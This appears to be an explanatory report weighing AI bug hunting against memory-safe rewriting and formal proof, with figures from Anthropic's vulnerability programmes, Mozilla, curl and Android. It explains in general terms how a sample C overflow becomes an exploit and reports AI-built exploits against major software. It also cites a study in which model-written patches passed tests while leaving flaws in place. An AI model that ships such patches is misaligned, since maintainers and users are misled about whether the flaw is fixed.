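# Should frontier AI cyber capability go to proof and memory-safe rewriting rather than bug hunting?

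## What do bug hunting, safe rewriting and proof each do to a piece of software?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something it should not, such as reveal a password or run the attacker's own code. People have traditionally found and repaired these flaws one at a time. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now do this work at scale. They can also rewrite a program in a language that rules out a whole class of flaws, or write a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program cannot misbehave in some stated way.

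### How memory errors become attacks

Suppose a program written in C receives messages over a network. The first byte of each message gives the number of bytes that follow. The program copies that many bytes into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory with room for 64.

```c
void parse(const uint8_t *msg, size_t received) {
    uint8_t buf[64];
    size_t n = msg[0];          /* length declared by the sender */
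    memcpy(buf, msg + 1, n);    /* copy n bytes into buf */
    /* ... */
}
```

C leaves it to the programmer to check that the copy fits, and this code has no such check. If a message declares 65 bytes, the last one is written to memory beyond the buffer. One stray byte may do no visible harm, but the declared length can be as high as 255, so a sender can overwrite up to 191 bytes past the end. The program usually stores a return address close to a buffer of this kind, and execution resumes at that address when the function finishes. An attacker who replaces it can take control of the program.

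This error is a buffer overflow, or out-of-bounds write. The missing check is the vulnerability, and a message that turns it into a working attack is an exploit. Writing an exploit often takes a lot of work. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that operating systems now place programs at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker may have to study the running program before an exploit works reliably.

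The other common memory error is use after free. A C program requests memory and releases ("frees") it afterwards. Suppose the same server keeps a record for each connected user and frees it when the user disconnects, but a timer still holds the record's address. The program soon reuses the freed memory, perhaps to store the next incoming message. When the timer runs out, the program treats that message as a user record. If such records include the address of a function to run next, the program takes that address from the message, so the sender can choose what it runs.

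Attackers exploit both errors. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), which ranks the weaknesses behind vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, places use after free second and out-of-bounds write third. The top weakness is a different kind of flaw, in which an attacker inserts operating system commands into a program's input.

### Bug hunting and patches

Bug hunting means searching existing software for individual vulnerabilities so that somebody can patch them. A patch is a change to the program that removes a flaw, and it protects only those who install it. Here the bug hunter reports a message that declares 65 bytes, and the maintainer, who looks after the code, adds a line before the copy that rejects the message if `n` is greater than 64.

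Much automatic bug hunting relies on fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and vary it further. To fuzz a library, a collection of code for other programs to use, developers write a fuzz entry point, which is a small test program that feeds the generated input to one part of the library. They also build the code with extra checks, so that an invalid memory access crashes the program when it might otherwise silently corrupt data. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice in OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source projects.

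A fuzzer would catch the faulty parser almost at once, since 191 of the 256 possible values of the first byte overflow the buffer. It would do much worse if the parser first verified a cryptographic signature, because random bytes almost never pass that check. Bugs that need very large inputs can also be hard for a fuzzer to find, and Lim and colleagues mention some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

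Logic bugs are harder to detect. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. If the server deletes an account without checking who sent the request, nothing crashes, so a tool that relies on crashes to find bugs will miss it. A language model can at least compare the code with what it is evidently meant to do. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

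Models can also do the work that older tools leave to people, such as writing fuzz entry points, running the fuzzer, sorting through the crashes and proposing fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (February 2026) reported that one model had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries.

Each of those flaws still needs its own repair, and fixing one does little to fix other flaws nearby. For example, if a message to the patched parser declares 60 bytes but carries only 10, it passes the new check, and the program copies the 10 bytes plus the next 50 bytes in memory. If the program later echoes the buffer back to the sender, it may leak a secret. This out-of-bounds read comes from the same line of code as the overflow, but a report about the number 65 doesn't reveal it.

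Some patches block one route to a vulnerability but leave its cause in place, which CSET warns against as "patching the exploit". For example, a maintainer might reject long messages at the network connection, while a feature for importing saved messages still calls the same parser without the check. Retrying the original exploit would not reveal the mistake.

### Rewriting in a memory-safe language

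Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. A memory-safe language enforces this by default, through its compiler (the tool that translates source code into processor instructions) and through checks while the program runs. Java and Python are memory-safe, but they depend on garbage collection, a process that runs alongside the program and reclaims unused memory. Appel notes in *Modular Verification for Computer Security* (2016) that some low-level code, such as operating-system kernels and cryptographic routines, cannot easily tolerate garbage collection. Rust doesn't need it, so Rust is the usual candidate to replace C and C++.

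In Rust a buffer carries its own length. If the programmer makes the same mistake of forgetting to compare the declared length with 64, the program makes the comparison anyway. When a message declares 65 bytes, the program stops before writing anything outside the buffer. It also stops when a message declares 60 bytes but carries 10. The main attraction of rewriting is that it deals with memory errors that no bug hunter has yet reported.

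Rust prevents use after free with a different mechanism, its ownership rule. Every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the value by holding a reference to it, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference could outlive the value. It also rejects any program in which one part could change a value while another holds an ordinary reference to it. A program in which the timer held the address of a freed user record would therefore not compile. The programmer would have to change the design, perhaps by having the timer store the user's number and look up the record again. Translating C into Rust can thus require redesigning parts of a program.

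The first problem that remains after a rewrite in Rust is the crash. An attacker who can stop a server with one message can send it again after every restart, and for some victims the outage does enough damage on its own. A good Rust parser would reject the bad length and carry on, but Rust also allows programmers to write one that crashes.

Logic errors also survive a safe rewrite. The server that deletes accounts on anyone's request will still do so in Rust. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks out-of-bounds write fifth. Memory safety removes none of the four weaknesses ranked above it, which are three kinds of attack on web applications and missing authorization, the error in the account example.

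The guarantee itself also has a gap, because the compiler can't check some necessary operations, such as controlling hardware directly and calling old C libraries. Rust lets programmers mark the code for these operations as unsafe, and the programmer is then responsible for its memory safety. The marks show reviewers where to look, but mistakes in unsafe code are common. Lean (2026), the project behind a proof tool of the same name, attributes about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to it.

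### Specification, proof and proof checker

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers. The specification states precisely what the program must or must not do. As Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, a test can show that a bad input exists by finding one, whereas a proof makes a claim about all inputs. Testing a program on a million harmless messages doesn't show that the next one will be harmless.

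A specification for the parser could require that, for any message, every write to the buffer falls at a position from 0 to 63. The proof for the patched version covers every message in two cases. If the declared length *n* is greater than 64, the program rejects the message and writes nothing. If *n* is at most 64, the copy fills positions 0 to *n* − 1 (none if *n* is 0), and *n* − 1 is at most 63. The proof would be just as short if the length field had eight bytes and about 18 quintillion possible values, far too many for a fuzzer to try.

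The proof fails for the unpatched version because nothing in the code ensures that *n* is at most 64. Attempting a proof is therefore also a way to find bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model restate one of the company's programs in formal terms, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the result but add that such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct.

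By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. CSET counts this among the fundamental limits on finding vulnerabilities. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so people and models may still find a proof for a particular program.

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. The specification above covers only writes, so the patched parser satisfies it and still reads past the end of a short message. If the specification also confines reads to the bytes received, the proof fails until the programmer adds another check. Appel makes a similar point with a function that should return the smallest number in a list. A weak specification requires only that the result be no greater than any number in the list, so a function that always returned the lowest number the machine can represent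 would satisfy it. A stronger specification also requires the result to be in the list. Both assume a list with at least one element, so neither covers an empty one. Memory safety is a fairly weak specification, and Appel considers it insufficient for code that protects other programs, because a cryptographic library, for example, must also compute the right answer.

Proofs about real programs are far too long and tedious for people to check by eye, so people use a proof checker, a small program in tools such as Rocq, Lean and Isabelle that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. This suits language models unusually well. As Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction*, it does not matter if they sometimes produce nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Before models could do this work, experts wrote the proofs by hand, which took 20 person-years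 for the 8,700 lines of the operating-system kernel seL4. Kleppmann expected the difficulty to shift to the specification, since a checker cannot establish whether the stated property is the one people wanted.

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes to be correct, including the specification, the proof checker, and a mathematical model of the machine that runs the program. If the proof is about C source code, the trusted base normally also includes the compiler, and compilers have bugs. Some recent projects avoid relying on the compiler by reasoning about machine code, the instructions the processor runs. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal down to the machine code.

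Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes similar work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. The project used existing fuzz entry points so that it didn't have to write specifications. It set out to prove that the compiled test program for each entry point doesn't crash on any input below 64 megabytes.

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz entry point typically uses a library in only one way. In their example, a library supplies data in portions, and the entry point reads once into a 64-byte buffer and stops. The library limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length remaining, so a program that requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source reads 16 bytes past the end. A proof that the entry point never crashes would still be valid, because it reads only once. For reasons like this,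 Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they verified.

### Proof and replacement are separate choices

Proof can be applied to existing software. In 2015, Appel and three co-workers proved that existing C code for message authentication in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, was correct and secure under standard assumptions. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, used AI agents to verify the memory safety of parts of a production compression library. The agents wrote the proofs, people approved every specification, and Rocq checked the results. The team had to restructure one large function that their tools could not handle in its original form, but the library remained in C and its users would not have to switch to a different one.

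Conversely, most Rust programs come with no proof beyond what the compiler establishes. Rewriting and proof can also be combined. A developer can generate a new program from a specification using a method that guarantees the two match, or rewrite the program in Rust and use proof only for the parts the compiler can't check. According to Lean, a team at Google is building tools for the second approach, which place formal specifications in the comments beside unsafe code. Developers can still hunt for bugs in a program after rewriting it, proving it correct, or both.

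Nobody can do all of this for all software. Computing time used for a proof can't be used to search for bugs. Good specifications take time from experts, who are scarce. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, must judge every bug report and patch, and they would have to agree to maintain a rewritten library in a language they may not know. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends, among other things, verifying small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with plans for their adoption, while pursuing other measures that reach larger programs sooner. The practical question is which code should get a proof or a rewrite and which should be searched for bugs, given limited model time, expert time and maintainers' attention.

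## How much security has AI bug hunting delivered so far?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed nearly 38,000 possible vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software, and it knew of patches for 629. Companies that search their own code have turned findings into fixes much faster. The difference arises mostly after a model finds a possible flaw, when people have to confirm it, report it, fix it and install the fix.

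### One flaw in Firefox

In early 2026 Anthropic tried Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, on the web browser Firefox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that after twenty minutes the model flagged a use-after-free error in the JavaScript engine, which runs code supplied by web pages. One researcher reproduced the error in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest Firefox, and two colleagues then confirmed it. The team sent Mozilla, which develops the browser, a report with a patch that Claude had written. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

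A backlog of findings awaiting validation formed almost immediately. Mozilla reduced it by asking for all the findings in bulk, without a human check of each one. The model went through nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities that the model had found within two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. According to Anthropic, the 22 vulnerabilities were more than all sources together had reported in any single month of that year. Most of the fixes reached hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148.

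Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). As Firefox's developer, Mozilla completed every step itself, from finding the flaws to fixing them and shipping the new version.

Most of the 271 flaws were probably already in the code when Opus 4.6 searched it and missed them, since Firefox 150 came only two versions after Firefox 148. We can't tell from the number of flaws repaired how many remain, and a better model may well find hundreds more.

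### What the wider searches found

Anthropic had already run a broader search with the same model, Opus 4.6, which found the more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software that Axios reported. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced them in February 2026. They gave the model a virtual machine, the latest version of each project and ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, with no special instructions for using them. They concentrated on memory errors, which are fairly easy to confirm from a crash or with the extra checks that fuzzing relies on. The model removed duplicates and ranked the remaining crashes. Human researchers then validated each vulnerability and, at first, wrote every patch by hand.

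Developers had run fuzzers on some of these projects for years, but the model found bugs the fuzzers had missed, partly by reading the code and its history. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files, it first tried fuzzing and then manual analysis, without success. It then read the code's change history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the new protection. It soon produced a file that crashed the program.

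Finding the flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, required understanding the file format. The library's code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. GIF compression builds a table of previously encountered sequences and inserts a "clear" code into the output when the table is full. The model found that an image designed to fill the table could make the compressed version larger than the original and overflow the buffer. A fuzzer could execute every line and every branch of CGIF and still miss this flaw, because only a very specific sequence of operations triggers it.

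Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that after a month the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. No outside body has published a check of that total. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, rated 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

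A separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects provides firmer evidence. Mythos Preview listed 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic projected that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which assumes that reviewers would confirm the rest of the 6,202 at the same rate.

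### Where the findings wait

Anthropic's public dashboard follows the open-source findings through each later stage. The table gives its totals for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Models listed as candidates | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |
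| Users installed | no count |

The longest queue was for human review, with more than 31,000 candidates that outside firms had not looked at. Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without that review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. It also held back many confirmed flaws because nobody had the capacity to report them. The next long queue was at the maintainers, who had about 4,500 reports without a known patch.

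VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, takes a much harsher view of the same programme. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public register of individual findings. That was only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since then. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers and had no fix on record.

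Garrity compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives a fix rate of about 0.6%. This rate is a poor measure of how well bug hunting works because the 37,966 findings are candidates, some of which may not be vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced before triage.

The smaller number is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard's total of 629 patches, which includes fixes from maintainers who never replied to the report. Garrity himself had traced 442 entries in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed. A fairer rate is 629 of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received, or 12%.

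Maintainers have not yet had time to fix some of the remaining 88%. Many of the reports were recent, and by convention finders keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the maintainer can repair it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relayed figures showing that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, by 22 May. By November the share had doubled to 12%, even though the number of reports had more than tripled. Anthropic also probably misses some fixes, because maintainers don't announce all of them and it has to search the code for the rest.

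But delay doesn't explain all of the open reports. In May Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If the repair itself takes about that long, nobody has started on most of the open reports. Several maintainers told the company they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

The number of duplicates on the dashboard rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, apparently because Anthropic marked many of them in a clean-up for the November update. Garrity took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited in the queue, but the dashboard counts an entry as a duplicate when it describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates still reflect badly on the quality of the reports, since maintainers had received some of the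 same bugs more than once.

### Reported, patched and installed

Users remain exposed to a reported bug until the maintainer patches it and they install the patch. The patch can also show attackers where the flaw is in copies that haven't been updated. Anthropic notes on its dashboard that a patch may not be widely installed, and it publishes no installation figures.

The gap between the last two stages varies widely between programs. Mozilla could send the new Firefox directly to its users. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library in billions of devices, that let an attacker forge certificates and so imitate a bank's website. The library's developers have patched it, but a device maker that built wolfSSL into a product still has to take the new version, test it and get it onto devices that customers may have owned for years. The dashboard counts the flaw as patched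 once the library's developers release the fix.

### Why Mozilla kept up and volunteers often could not

Mozilla repairs its own browser and decides when to release it. It also told Anthropic which kinds of test case it wanted. Ben Asher and colleagues report that Mozilla's team trusted the submissions because they came with a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the flaw and a candidate patch. An engineer could run the test and see the crash without first judging whether the report was plausible. Some of the crashes had no bearing on security, but Mozilla had the resources to separate those from the rest.

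Other companies that own their code have also moved quickly. Anthropic's business customers used a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the customers' ownership of the code, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive the report from a stranger. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year and credited language models for the volume. Cornelißen points out that the open-source ledger omits whatever Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The ledger is therefore a poor measure of the programme's effect on commercial software.

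curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a quite different experience. In May its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview, which yielded one low-severity vulnerability. In the autumn he received 45 more reports. Of the 34 that the project had published by early November, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and left nine undecided. Since 26 October curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, as ordinary bugs, because of what Stenberg called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

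The curl results and the security firms' figure, 94.2% of reviewed findings confirmed by November, measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. The firms' figure covers only the 17% of candidates they had examined, and it counts a real bug as valid even if the maintainer already knew of it or did not intend to fix it. A maintainer judges whether the bug can harm users of the program. The later curl reports also came through a service that sends findings without human review.

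Anthropic introduced that service, OSS Scanner, in October. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the company's lack of human reviewers as the reason. Projects that choose to enrol get reports directly from the model, and their maintainers do the review work that Anthropic's contractors did before. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed.

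Fewer and better reports might achieve more. Cornelißen's own small AI bug-hunting project checks each finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. The result is self-reported, the effort is much smaller, and he may have picked projects with responsive maintainers, but it fits what Mozilla said about trust.

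*Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, from the Austrian university JKU, proposes to automate that check. Agents would have to supply a working exploit with every claim, and the system would discard any claim whose exploit failed, so false alarms would take up computing time instead of reviewers' time. This would not settle whether a real crash matters, which was the question in many of the Firefox reports.

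Maintainers will also have less time to fix serious flaws. Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for such flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

### Patches written by models

Maintainers' backlog might shrink if models could also write the patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, was sceptical at first but later called some AI-generated patches "pretty good", according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend giving the model two automatic checks. One replays the original attack to see whether it still works, and the other runs the program's existing tests to see whether the patch broke anything. The model revises its patch until it passes both. They still advise maintainers to review the patch as they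 would any outsider's code. Mozilla wrote its own patches for the Firefox flaws.

A patch can pass both checks and still leave the program vulnerable. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet studied this for the password company 1Password in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities in programs such as Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. All six were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the official patches in training. Depending on the run, the models had one attempt, could test and revise, or were free to explore. The researchers also varied the instructions and sometimes gave the models wrong or incomplete information.

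A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known route to the vulnerability and introduced no faulty behaviour, and few patches met this standard. The models often protected only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the test but left the cause in place. CSET calls this mistake patching the exploit. Some patches also subtly changed the program's behaviour.

The study probably makes models look worse than they would on routine work, because the researchers chose vulnerabilities with complicated official patches. The two models also did much of the grading, each reviewing the other's patches while people examined disagreements. Both models now have successors. A model could easily write the one extra line needed to fix the 65-byte overflow in the earlier parser example. But for complicated flaws, the maintainer still has to understand the cause to judge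 the patch, and understanding it is a large part of the work.

### Would attackers have used these flaws?

VulnCheck had counted 93,450 CVE entries published in 2026 by 9 November. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) put the total at more than 100,000 by the middle of the month. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in 2026 to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

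When attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, most patches remove a flaw that nobody would have used. Patching still makes sense, because defenders rarely know in advance which flaws attackers will choose, but the number of fixes is a poor guide to the number of attacks prevented. If the share stays level while the total number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

Attackers have exploited two of the 442 vulnerabilities that Garrity traced to Anthropic, and he concludes that the danger was exaggerated. The general rate of exploitation would predict about six, but the difference is small, many of the flaws became public only recently, and early patching would also keep the number down. One of the two exploited flaws, in the publishing platform Ghost, let visitors without an account insert commands into a database query and read anything in the database.

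Whether models can exploit the flaws is another indication of whether the flaws matter. In February Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the Firefox vulnerabilities. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two that worked, and only in a test version without some of the browser's usual defences. By October an unreleased research model had produced five complete attacks on some of the world's most widely used software, which Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes. One took control of a Linux machine without any action by its user, and two needed a single click in Chrome or Safari. Another bypassed the Android lock screen, and the last disabled Windows machines remotely.

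### Errors of logic in software as it stands

Those five attacks are also a good reason to hunt for bugs. People already depend on Chrome, Windows and Linux, which are enormous. A bug hunter can start on the version that is already running, without a specification or an agreement to change languages. Once the developer has a patch, it can ship the same product to the same users. Any plan to rewrite these programs or prove them correct would leave most of their code unchanged for a long time, and someone has to look for the flaws in that code in the meantime.

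Bug hunting also finds errors unrelated to memory. Roughly a quarter of the CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard in November concern injected commands, faulty authentication, misuse of cryptography and similar mistakes. In Rocket.Chat, a messaging platform, an attacker could bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers. One of the wolfSSL flaws was in a function that decrypts messages but failed to check the tag showing whether a message had been altered in transit. Unaltered messages decrypted correctly and nothing crashed. A faithful translation of the function into Rust would also have left out the check.

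A crash is a sign of an error in almost any program, but very few programs need a rule like "the decryption function must check the authentication tag", and often nobody has written such rules down.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads Python code and its documentation and infers properties that should always hold. For example, decoding an encoded text should return the original. The agent then writes tests that try many generated inputs in search of a counterexample. This lets a machine check for a suspected logic error, as long as the agent has inferred the right property.

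In December 2026, Anthropic compared four ways to find logic bugs, first testing them on historical bugs and then searching for unknown ones. The search for unknown bugs matters because a model's training data may include the historical ones, a worry that Ben Asher and colleagues had about their own early tests on old Firefox flaws. The simplest methods succeeded, which suggests that defenders can look for logic bugs without building elaborate tools around the model. It presumably also means that both defenders and attackers will get better at finding these bugs as models improve.

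Logic bugs are harder to confirm because they don't cause a crash. Someone who knows what the program is supposed to do, usually the maintainer, has to decide whether the model has found a flaw or misunderstood the design. Hunting is most needed for these bugs, but they also take the most time from maintainers, who have little to spare. Writing down the intended rule would make the next dispute easier to settle, and a precise enough rule could serve as a specification for a proof. While attempting its proofs for the 123 libraries, Anthropic found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

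## How many serious flaws would memory-safe languages remove?

In large C and C++ products, about 70% of serious vulnerabilities have been memory errors, and a memory-safe language would prevent most of them. The share is probably much lower across all software, since many programs already use memory-safe languages and have other kinds of flaws. Android provides the best evidence of what happens when a large project changes the language of its new code. Its memory errors fell by more than three quarters in five years, but its total number of flaws fell by much less.

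### Where the figure of 70% comes from

*A proactive approach to more secure code* (Microsoft, 2019) attributes to memory errors about 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixes and enters in the CVE catalogue. The figure draws on Microsoft's assessments of every vulnerability reported in its products since 2004, and is not limited to serious flaws. Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, said early in 2019 that the share had been around 70% for 12 years, according to a ZDNet story reposted on Slashdot. The share hardly moved even though Microsoft intensively reviewed its code, trained its programmers and ran tools that search source code for mistakes throughout that period.

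*Memory safety*, from the open-source Chromium project behind the Chrome browser, covers 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015. All of them affected the Stable channel, the version that most people use. About 70% of them, some 640, were memory errors. Half of those were use-after-free errors, which therefore made up about a third of the serious bugs.

The two counts agree although they cover different years and severities, probably because both companies' main products are written largely in C and C++. They are good evidence about browsers and operating systems, but little evidence about software such as a payroll system written in Java.

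### The share among all vulnerabilities

Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has attributed two thirds of the vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe languages to memory errors. That figure excludes flaws in programs written in Java, Python or PHP. To estimate the share of all recorded vulnerabilities that memory errors cause, we have to multiply two thirds by the fraction of recorded vulnerabilities that are in memory-unsafe code.

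If that fraction is 30%, memory errors make up 0.3 × 2/3 = 20% of all recorded vulnerabilities. If it is 50%, they make up 33%. About 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November 2026, so these shares give 20,000 and 33,000 memory errors, compared with 70,000 at the headline figure of 70%. Both fractions are assumptions, but MITRE's 2025 ranking suggests that the true share is well below 70%, because three of its top four weaknesses involve attacks on web applications, most of which run in memory-safe languages.

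Memory errors are more common among the flaws that attackers use. Google's Project Zero team tracks zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before the developer has a patch. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* describes memory errors as the overwhelming majority of these zero-days. thenote.app's *Secure by Design*, a summary of a Google post, puts the share at two thirds.

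MITRE's list of weaknesses behind known exploited vulnerabilities ranks command injection first and the two main memory errors second and third. It probably differs from the zero-day research because it covers a broader range of products. Zero-day research concentrates on phones, browsers and operating systems, which contain a lot of C and C++, while MITRE's list also includes routers and business web applications, where an attacker may only have to type a command into an input field.

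If memory errors are 20% of recorded vulnerabilities but two thirds of zero-days, a memory error is eight times as likely as another flaw to become a zero-day. Much of that difference may come from the attackers' targets, since people who want to break into phones have to look for flaws in the code that phones run.

### What happened on Android

Around 2019 the Android team began favouring memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old C and C++ in place. ThreatDown explains that Google counted the critical and high-severity flaws in Android's security bulletins, along with flaws its own staff reported. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all flaws fell from 76% to 24%, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. The 68% in that headline is the fall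 in the share, while the number of memory-safety flaws fell by at least 78%.

Dividing each count by its share gives the total number of flaws, assuming both cover the same set. The table uses 50 for the 2024 count, so that year's numbers are upper limits.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws | 223 | 50 |
| Share of all flaws | 76% | 24% |
| Implied total | 293 | 208 |
| Implied other flaws | 70 | 158 |

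The total fell by only about 29%, or somewhat more if the 2024 count of memory errors was well below 50, because the number of other flaws seems to have roughly doubled. Android grew over these years, and researchers who had fewer memory errors to report may have turned to other bugs. The rise in other flaws also accounts for part of the drop in memory errors' share of the total. If other flaws had stayed at 70, the 50 memory errors would have made up 42% of the total.

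The change of language is still the most likely reason for the fall in memory errors. Their share of Microsoft's flaws stayed at 70% through a decade of reviews and training, while their share of Android's fell by two thirds in five years. But Google also strengthened Android's defences in other ways, and there is no version of Android that kept to C++ for comparison.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. This figure covers Google's own code and third-party open-source code in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. In the first three quarters of that year, Google's developers also added slightly more lines of Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting deleted lines.

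All these figures predate the recent surge in AI bug hunting. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single monthly update with about as many fixes as the table implies for all of 2024, although the two totals may not cover the same components. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) shows that December's fixes still included memory errors, among them an out-of-bounds write in a video decoder and a memory corruption bug in the software for phone calls. Either bug could let an attacker run code without any action by the user. If AI models are now searching Android's old C++ for bugs, the share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors could rise for a while even if Google's programmers write no new ones.

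### Comparing new Rust with old C++

Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines for Android's C and C++.

The one Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before it reached a public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on a phone with Android's default memory allocator, which puts inaccessible memory around large buffers. The overflow ran into this memory and crashed the program. The crash also helped Google notice the bug, although the crash report didn't clearly identify an overflow as the cause.

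A density based on one flaw is very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for rare events extends up to about 5.6 flaws, or 1.1 per million lines. This is still about 900 times lower than the density for C and C++.

Rust code is also young, so people may not have found all its flaws yet. If the average line is two years old and people find half of all flaws within three years, they would have found 37% by now. The true density would then be about 0.5 per million lines, which is still far too low to close the gap.

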